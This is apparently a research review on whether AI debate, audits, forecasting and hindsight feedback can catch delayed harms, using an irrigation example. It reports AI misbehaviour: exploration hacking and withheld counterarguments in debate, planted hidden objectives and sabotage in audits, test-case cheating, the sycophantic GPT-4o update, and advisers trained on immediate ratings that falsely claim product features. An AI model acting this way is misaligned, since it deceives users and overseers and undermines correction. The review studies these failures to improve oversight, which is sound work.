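The argument also depends on human judgments being reliable enough and on the debate protocol preventing obfuscated arguments from winning. Buhl and colleagues do not think developers can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

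A major gap in the claim about equilibrium is that a model might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not missing out on high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. The researchers don't yet know how to get this evidence. One idea is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice. If her reward barely falls, Bob was probably not overlooking a much better reply.

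Even with a good guarantee, a rare harm could go unfound. The critic that never searched won 30% of debates, and the critic that searched first won 30.4%, so a test that allows debaters to fall one percentage point short of their best possible reward would pass the critic that never searches. The guarantee also concerns rewards from the judge, so it would not help find a harm that the judge would refuse to credit.

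### Why irreversible harms fall outside the argument

Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes cannot do serious damage. If a single decision can do at most *ρ* damage and developers retrain the agent after every *k* decisions, the total damage before the next correction is at most *ρ* × *k*. For example, if a bad research decision wastes at most £1,000 and *k* is 100, developers risk at most £100,000 per round, which a large company might accept.

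The irrigation plan fails this test because one approval can ruin an aquifer, which alone makes *ρ* too large. Retraining also corrects only the mistakes that the debates reveal. If they miss the seawater problem, the system will keep recommending heavy pumping until the first wells fail. At one plan a week, it would produce about 520 plans in ten years. If one plan in 1,000 did irreversible damage, the chance of at least one such plan in that time would be 41%.

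Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that two of their claims fail when the stakes are high. A low error rate is not enough if one error can be catastrophic, and continued training comes too late if it corrects the system only after that error. They suggest holding debates about several possible actions before carrying out any of them. A district could debate several irrigation plans this way before drilling. The extra debates would help with harms that a debate can expose, but not with a harm that every debate misses.

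### Harmful choices among acceptable answers

Harm can also build up from choices that each look acceptable. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, considers tasks with many good answers, such as giving research advice. A misaligned AI system could always give sound advice but never mention problems that the researchers had overlooked. Similarly, a system choosing among ten equally good sites for a new well in each of 100 districts might always pick the one nearest the sea. The system would not lose a debate over any single choice, but together the choices could put the whole coast at risk.

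The post proposes a game to make such choices unpredictable:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule does not label her answer as bad, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that scores as well and that the rule does not label as bad.

If Alice always chooses the site nearest the sea, Bob can choose a rule against that site and offer another that is just as good. So she has to vary her choices. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among all the high-scoring answers. If every bad answer has a good one close to it, at least half of her answers will then be good.

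A commenter objected that an otherwise well-behaved system might be pushed into giving bad answers half the time. The reply was that most high-scoring answers are probably harmless, so choosing among them at random would usually be safe. That seems plausible for computer code but may not hold for irrigation. If most of the plans that officials rate highly would pump too much water, a random choice among them will usually be harmful. The game is better suited to stopping a system from pursuing a hidden aim across many decisions than to finding a danger everyone overlooked. The post reports no experiments, and its authors are unsure how well the game would work with limited computing power.

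The commenter also pointed out that ordinary debate could handle the research example if people would recognise the missing problem once someone mentioned it. The difficult cases are those where people would not recognise the problem even after a good explanation.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Alignment audits are the nearest test of whether an investigator can discover something that nobody has described to it. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

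Automated auditors have had more trouble. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that solved the same exercise 13% of the time and tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This may overstate their ability, because the researchers also used the exercise to develop the system.

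Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could question a model at length and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the target model to continue.

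Thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool showed the investigator that the model's internal activity was related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An official could have the same trouble with the irrigation plan. The file may include readings from the coastal wells, but they will help only if the official thinks to ask about seawater.

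Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor examined five models. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work and planted nothing in the other two. With help from an automated auditor, the person identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and Treutlein and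 colleagues expect subtle sabotage to be much harder to catch.

All of these auditors knew there might be something to find, and they had no easier way to succeed than finding it. A critic in a debate lacks that knowledge and has easier ways to win. The audits also look for behaviour that already exists in a model, which an auditor can provoke and observe, but nobody can observe the tenth year of pumping in advance.

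True warnings are also harder to believe when harms are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 irrigation plans contain an unforeseen harm. A critic finds 58 of them but also raises false alarms about 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 plans, so only about one in ten of its warnings is true. If the judge cannot tell which warnings are true, and therefore believes only 10% of them instead of 50%, the critic that searches for a harm wins 0.2% of its debates instead of 1% and has even less reason to search.

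## Forecasts and counterfactuals that a judge cannot check

A critic that finds the seawater problem still has to convince an official who cannot see what happens in the tenth year. Its warning, "this plan will ruin the wells", combines a forecast that the wells will turn salty if the district pumps with a counterfactual claim that they would stay fresh if it never pumped.

Suppose the wells have a 60% chance of being salty after ten years with heavy pumping, and a 45% chance without it because the sea is rising. The plan adds 15 percentage points of risk. If the district pumps and the wells turn salty, Bob can blame the pumping, and Alice can say the sea would have made them salty anyway. The judge can't settle this even after ten years, because no one can observe what would have happened without the plan. If the wells stay fresh, Bob's 60% may still have been a good estimate.

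### The coin that nobody reveals

Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip whose result nobody reveals. The two debaters can make the same arguments for heads and tails with equal confidence. If the judge must still pick a winner, training will reward whichever style of argument the judge prefers.

A judge cannot check a forecast until the outcome is known. The comparison with a world without pumping is even harder to check, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened in that world.

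Debaters can still argue about whether a coin is biased by weighing it and counting how earlier tosses landed. They can likewise argue about whether the evidence supports a 60% or a 5% chance of salt. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each. Bob might say he is 70% sure the clay layer leaks, and Alice could then attack the claim only if 70% is too high. Irving and colleagues want experiments before anyone relies on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

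### A false forecast made of plausible steps

The halving protocol catches a lie about a deterministic simulation because a wrong final state requires at least one wrong step. Irving and colleagues point out that the protocol fails when the steps involve chance. Alice can choose the random outcome of every step so that each step looks ordinary but the final result is extremely unlikely.

Suppose the underground boundary between salt and fresh water moves each month by an independent random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one metre. Over 100 months the variances add up to 100, so the total movement has a standard deviation of √100, or 10 metres. About 95% of the time, the boundary ends within 20 metres of where it started.

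Alice wants the district to approve the plan, so she claims that the boundary retreats towards the sea by exactly one metre every month. Bob disputes the result, and they keep halving the period until one month is left. For that month, Alice claims a retreat of one metre. Retreats at least that large happen in about 16% of months, so the judge accepts the step and Alice wins. But her total of 100 metres is ten standard deviations from the average, and the chance of a retreat that large is about 1 in 10²³.

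She could also be more careful. A retreat of 0.3 metres a month would look normal, but over 100 months it adds up to 30 metres, which has a probability of about 1 in 740. An evaluator watching a simulated future month by month would also struggle to notice it.

Irving and colleagues consider three remedies:

- **Fix the random numbers in the question.** The simulation becomes deterministic, and halving works again. But real AI systems probably could not learn to answer such questions, especially when small early differences grow into large later ones. A fixed list of random numbers also describes only one possible future, while the official needs to know how likely the harmful ones are.
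- **Find a measurement that looks wrong.** Bob could add up Alice's monthly movements and show that they fail to cancel out. This works here, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a measurement always exists. Suppose the wells fail only after three dry summers in a row, which has a 30% chance of happening within the decade. Alice can present a future with ordinary rainfall and no such run. Nothing in it looks odd, because 70% of honest simulations also have no such run, but the official never sees the 30% risk.
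- **Show a different plausible future.** Bob could present one with three dry summers in a row, which would show that a single simulation cannot settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to a plan with a one-in-a-million risk, since each month of his disaster would also look plausible.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the debaters draw random numbers jointly, so neither can choose them. If they disagree about the probability of one step, the judge samples that step many times and compares the results with the claimed probability.

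Small errors remain a problem, because an error of about 1/*T* in each of *T* steps can greatly change the final probability. Suppose salt has a 1% chance of breaking through in any month, and Alice says the chance is zero. The true chance of a breakthrough within 100 months is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The judge would have to repeat a single month about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakthrough. The judge can do that in a computer model but not in a real aquifer, where each month happens only once.

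### Arguing that nobody can know

A debater who admits ignorance has to show that it is justified. Irving and colleagues explain how this could work with a board game that may be too long to finish. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to find out who wins. The debaters then play up to 100 moves, with Bob trying to finish the game quickly and Alice trying to delay. Alice has justified her ignorance unless Bob succeeds, which would show that the question could be answered within 100 moves.

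In the irrigation debate, Bob would have to give a short argument that settles the forecast. He might show that 18 of 20 districts with the same geology lost their wells. If he has only a computer model that nobody has tested on this coast, Alice should win.

But a debate can only show that these two debaters could not settle the matter in the time they had. A month of drilling might settle it. Irving and colleagues also concede that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice confident answers to questions where ignorance was justified.

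The district also has to decide what to do when the judge's verdict is "unknown", and debate does not supply a rule for this. If officials approve every plan that nobody has shown to be harmful, a debater who favours pumping gains by making the future look unknowable. The opponent gains in the same way if officials reject every plan that nobody has shown to be safe.

### Base rates and mechanisms

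When nobody can check a forecast, the debaters can use facts about the past and present, such as base rates, which measure how often something has happened in similar cases. Using base rates rewards the debater who finds good records, and the judge can check those records. If the debaters disagree about the failure rate in 1,024 coastal districts, they can halve the list ten times, each time keeping a half they disagree about, and send someone to look at the one district left. Irving and colleagues note that the judge must be able to understand how each part of the list is described.

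The weakness is that debaters can choose different sets of similar cases. Alice might cite all coastal wells, of which 10% have failed, while Bob cites wells in sandy ground within two kilometres of the sea, of which 60% have failed. Both numbers can be accurate, so the judge has to decide which group is the better comparison for these wells, and that requires some understanding of why wells fail.

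A mechanism explains how the harm would come about. Asking for one favors debaters who can connect present facts to future ones, but a mechanism can also make an unlikely story sound convincing. If a warning depends on five independent links that are each 80% likely, the chain has a 33% chance of holding. The evidence that people and machines judge stories badly is mixed, but *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions and found that the models forecast worse when prompted to answer with a narrative, even when given the same news articles.

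### Scoring forecasts that resolve soon

Developers could reward debaters for accurate forecasts of events that resolve quickly, and hope that the skill carries over to events that resolve slowly. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, the best possible average, while one who says 100% averages 0.30. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

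Small changes to a scoring rule can stop it from rewarding honest forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes this problem for questions that close early if the event occurs. Suppose a question runs for 100 days, and a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that the event will happen on day ten and no chance of it happening later. The first ten days make up the forecaster's whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of it otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by announcing 34% on those days instead of 5%. A question about when the wells will turn salty would have the same structure, so careless scoring could reward false alarms.

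Debaters could also commit to predictions about early signs of harm. Bob might predict that salt in the well nearest the sea will rise by at least 3% in the first year, and Alice might predict that it won't. This helps when the harm has early signs and both debaters agree on what they are. If salt moves undetected beneath the fresh water for eight years, the first-year reading will be the same whether or not the wells will eventually be ruined.

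### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into separate groups. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to research the question and answer honestly, each person does best by doing the same.

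Honesty is only one stable outcome, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say 500 million after careful work, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, only the careful answer remains stable.

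In a first test, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, a few weeks ahead, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Karger and colleagues offered one group prizes for Brier-style accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records (reciprocal scoring). They told a third group that accuracy would not affect the prizes. The median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, with lower numbers meaning smaller errors. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against reality, though it did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible.

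This result is weaker evidence about ten-year forecasts than it may seem, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The scores therefore still depended indirectly on those outcomes. For this reason, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, considers this set-up closer to a different method, in which forecasters are scored against a trusted stand-in for the truth.

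The second test was closer to the irrigation problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

Agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy. The median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The official count was just under 379,000 for 2020 and had reached almost 317,000 for 2021 by the end of September. These errors do not show that the policy comparisons were wrong, because nobody could observe the alternatives. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home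 order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

For delayed harms, the most serious flaw is that forecasters can earn more by ignoring private information. Suppose one hydrologist has seen an unpublished drilling record that reveals a gap in the clay. If she expects the other team not to know about it, she earns more by forecasting as if the clay were intact. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the record, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But this remedy fails when almost nobody would think to look for the danger.

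Debate might help here, because Bob could show the drilling record to both teams before they make their forecasts. Using AI models as the forecasters would be cheaper, but two copies of one model could give almost identical forecasts even with no information about the aquifer. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and reciprocal scoring would reward those shared mistakes.

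### Consistency checks and conditional forecasts

A judge can check today whether a debater's forecasts are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that follow from the logic of probability. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not must add up to 100%. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, the first cannot be more likely than the second. A debater who gives a 30% chance of salt within ten years and a 20% chance within twenty breaks the last rule.

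These checks reward coherence and can expose a number that a debater made up for one argument. Developers could ask separate copies of the debater the related questions, as in cross-examination, so that no copy knows the others' answers. But a debater that gives every question about salt a 0% chance, and its opposite 100%, passes every check while being wrong about the wells. Training a model on these checks could teach it to lie more coherently.

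The official can use conditional forecasts to compare the two worlds, asking how likely salt is if the district adopts the plan and how likely it is if the district does not. Only one of the two forecasts will be scored, and the difference between them may not measure the plan's effect.

Suppose officials approve heavy pumping only where surveys find thick clay.

| Ground | Chance of salt without pumping | Chance of salt with pumping | Officials' decision |
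|---|---|---|---|
| Thick clay | 5% | 10% | Approve |
| No clay | 20% | 60% | Reject |

An accurate forecaster who doesn't yet know which kind of ground it is gives a 10% chance of salt in the wells if officials approve the plan and 20% if they reject it. These forecasts make the plan look as if it protects the wells, although it makes salt more likely on both kinds of ground. Karger and colleagues give a similar example. Governments may impose mask mandates when many people are dying, so an accurate forecaster can predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that it saves lives.

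Their solution is to ask what would happen if someone imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the right question, but nobody can score the answer against an outcome, so they combine it with reciprocal scoring. Choosing at random which districts may pump would produce outcomes to score, but it would also ruin some of the wells.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind the best people.

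### What months of argument changed

FRI has run two long exchanges between people who disagree about distant catastrophes. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts.

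The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

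FRI then organised a smaller exchange about AI alone, with 22 participants. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage reproduced by the blog Ethical Psychology, argued that the disagreement could not be due to a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, because participants had so much of both that they would otherwise have changed their minds more.

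These results are discouraging for debate about long-term harm, but they don't test its main assumption. The participants were both debaters and judges, and many had held their views for years. An official with no strong opinion about the aquifer might be easier to persuade, as the people who judged debates about unfamiliar technologies were. The true risk is also unknown, so we can't say which group should have changed its view.

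Scientists who design a study with their opponents can at least collect new data. Even so, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of those surveyed reported some change of belief, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### AI help with forecasting

AI assistants can improve people's forecasts of near events. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those with a capable assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts, even when the capable assistant was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. With one unusual question excluded, the assistant without these flaws raised accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

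So people may benefit from a model's knowledge, or from thinking longer, without being able to tell good advice from bad. This is encouraging if assistants are honest but imperfect. However, an assistant trying to get a plan approved could be wrong about the wells while being right about many small things, and the experiment did not test whether people would notice the error.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after reading one another's reasoning. Three models answered each of 202 questions separately, read all three answers, and then answered again. The researchers took the median forecast before and after this exchange.

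When the three models came from different companies and had the same background information, the exchange lowered their average error, measured by log loss, from 0.501 to 0.481. This means the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. When all three were copies of one model, their error rose slightly after the exchange.

Even the small gain is uncertain. Its *p*-value was 0.017, but the researchers tested four combinations without correcting for this, and a simple correction would raise it to about 0.07. The exchange was also cooperative. No model had to attack another's forecast, and no weaker judge had to choose between forecasts. It is still the closest of these experiments to debate about the future, and its failure with identical models suggests that self-play might fail too.

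### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems have become much better forecasters in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still better than AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

On 5 September, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. AI systems also came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. According to the article, an FRI analysis in July had suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on FRI's own set of questions.

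Both results warrant caution. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck can affect the ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), in the newsletter Telling the Future, compares such wins to exhibition matches, although its author works with one of the AI forecasting companies. Lightning Rod, which has its own model in FRI's ranking, points out in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters in FRI's comparison were last surveyed in 2024, on different questions.

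We can no longer safely assume that a human expert will forecast next season's events better than an AI system. This makes it easier to meet the condition that a debater should know more than the judge, but it does not help the judge recognise a debater that forecasts less accurately than it could.

### From months to decades

The questions in these contests resolve within months. Forecasting skill extends further. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is less than a tenth of the time it takes to ruin the wells.

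FRI's tournament can be used to test forecasts over a few years, because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI reports that participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
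|---|---|---|
| AI score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI score reached on QuALITY, the story questions used in debate experiments | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

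Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. FRI attributes this to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Both rules fail when a harm is delayed, because the wells stay fresh for years before they stop being fresh.

Missing rare harms also barely affects a forecaster's average score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans will ruin an aquifer. A forecaster who gives every plan a 0% chance of harm has an average Brier score of 0.01, which is almost perfect. A much better forecaster who gives a 50% chance to 20 plans, including all ten harmful ones, and 0% to the rest has a score of 0.005. The second forecaster could save ten districts, but results on other questions would easily hide such a small difference in scores.

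FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100, so short-term records could not show whose long-term forecasts to trust in this disagreement. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that the benefits of better forecasting methods may be limited to the next one to five years, though they think those benefits would still be very large.

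How far ahead a forecast can be trusted probably depends on its subject. Water moves through rock according to stable physical laws, so a ten-year forecast for an aquifer may be more reliable than a two-year forecast for a new technology. But the district's future also depends on how much its farmers decide to pump and what they will be growing by then.

Developers could use old cases to measure this without waiting. They could give an AI system only the records available in 2010 and ask which coastal wells would be salty by 2020. Forecasting companies already test their systems on snapshots of past data. The main danger is leakage, since a model's training data may include later documents that contain the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, cites leakage as a reason to doubt several reports that AI had matched superforecasters. A model trained only on older documents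 would avoid the problem, and its record over many past decades would be much better evidence than a win in a seasonal contest. That record would cover dangers that have occurred before, such as seawater ruining wells, but not kinds of harm that have never happened.

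## Harms that appear only after deployment

Developers discover some harms only by releasing a model and watching how people use it. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

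OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because the evaluations and A/B test looked good, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

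The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but made the model sycophantic when combined. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

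The A/B test was unlikely to correct this, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Users who enjoy flattery will probably raise all three, so the test would miss much the same problems as the training did.

This harm was also relatively easy to find because anyone could see the flattery in the replies, and OpenAI recognised the problem after about two days of use. If a reply had encouraged someone to make a decision that ended a friendship a year later, nobody could have known about that harm within those two days.

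### How people rate such conversations at the time and later

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to an AI system that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI at all. Those with an AI system discussed personal matters with it every other day.

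People who used the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

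The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. Random assignment still makes it much better evidence of causation than an ordinary survey. A developer who relied on the session ratings would have chosen the system with the worse result.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's value judgments with the AI's, or hand personal decisions over to it. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential for these harms in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard with only four levels.

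Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases. These figures count conversations that could cause harm, because the researchers usually could not see what people did next.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

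| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User seems to have made a value judgment against their own values | Lower |
| User seems to have acted against their own values | Lower |

Some people in the last group sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it.

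Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings don't show that people like such conversations at first and dislike them later. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify many of the cases in the last two rows, so the low ratings there partly reflect how the cases were selected. The false beliefs are more worrying because the people who adopted them mostly went on believing them and had no reason to complain. Asking them later would therefore not have revealed the harm.

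A reward model may not correct for this, even if it is trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model by writing 360 prompts that invited harmful answers and generating 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses the model scored highest did not change the share of harmful ones much.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

People can rate an AI system's output before they see its consequences (foresight feedback) or after (hindsight feedback). Foresight feedback depends on what people expect to happen, and the output can change what they expect. An AI adviser can therefore earn a higher rating by making people too optimistic.

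Developers can't wait years for every rating or let people come to harm to get one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A user asks an AI adviser for help with a decision.
2. The user decides.
3. A world model, which is an AI model that predicts events, simulates the result.
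4. An evaluator sees the result and rates the advice.
5. The developers train the adviser on the ratings.

The experiments covered shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each case offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The adviser could see all the features, though some were listed as unspecified, while the user had to ask about them. Another AI model simulated the user, the evaluator and the world.

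The researchers also calculated how good each decision really was, which they called its true utility. A user who buys nothing scores 0. A user who buys something without the feature they need scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and the two that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 0.77. Buying a $1,010 television without 8K scores −1.

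The table shows the results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, after training on the shopping task. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the adviser's own model simulated the result | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training with immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, and the adviser learned to claim that products had features they lacked. True utility rose when the feedback came from simulated hindsight instead. The researchers found the same pattern with restaurants and courses. Training a second model only on shopping also changed its answers outside shopping. Its average score on tests of factual reliability rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback.

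Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained advisers.

| | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two advisers apart until they learned whether they had bought the right product. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice. But the study used prewritten answers and only ten scenarios. Half of the participants finished in under five minutes, so the "long-term" rating came a few minutes after the first, and nobody had experienced the effects of a bad purchase over time.

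### Keeping the simulation independent of the adviser

The method works only if the adviser's words affect the simulated result through the user's actions alone. To ensure this, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the adviser falsely says that a television has 8K resolution and the customer buys it, the world model then uses the television's real features, so the customer is disappointed and the adviser gains nothing by lying.

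This is harder to arrange for the irrigation plan, because the adviser writes the plan and the world model has to read it. Suppose the plan says "a layer of clay will keep the seawater out". If the world model treats this as true, it might simulate salty wells in 5% of futures instead of 30%. Training would reward the adviser for writing that sentence even if there were no clay, and the adviser would then be misleading the world model instead of the official.

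Developers could give the world model only the physical instructions, such as how much water to pump from each well, and take the facts about the ground from a separate survey. But they cannot do this when the words themselves cause the harm. To simulate how years of flattery affect a friendship, the world model has to read the flattery, which may mislead it.

An adviser can benefit from errors in an independent world model even if, as Liang and colleagues argue, those errors give it no incentive to distort the model. If the world model always underestimates damage from deep wells, training will favour plans with deep wells, much as in judge hacking.

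### Why a purchase is easier to simulate than ten years of social change

In the shopping task, a table of features already contains the right answer. One person makes one decision, the result is known at once, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Over ten years, many people respond to each other's decisions, and changes in work, family and politics affect them too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

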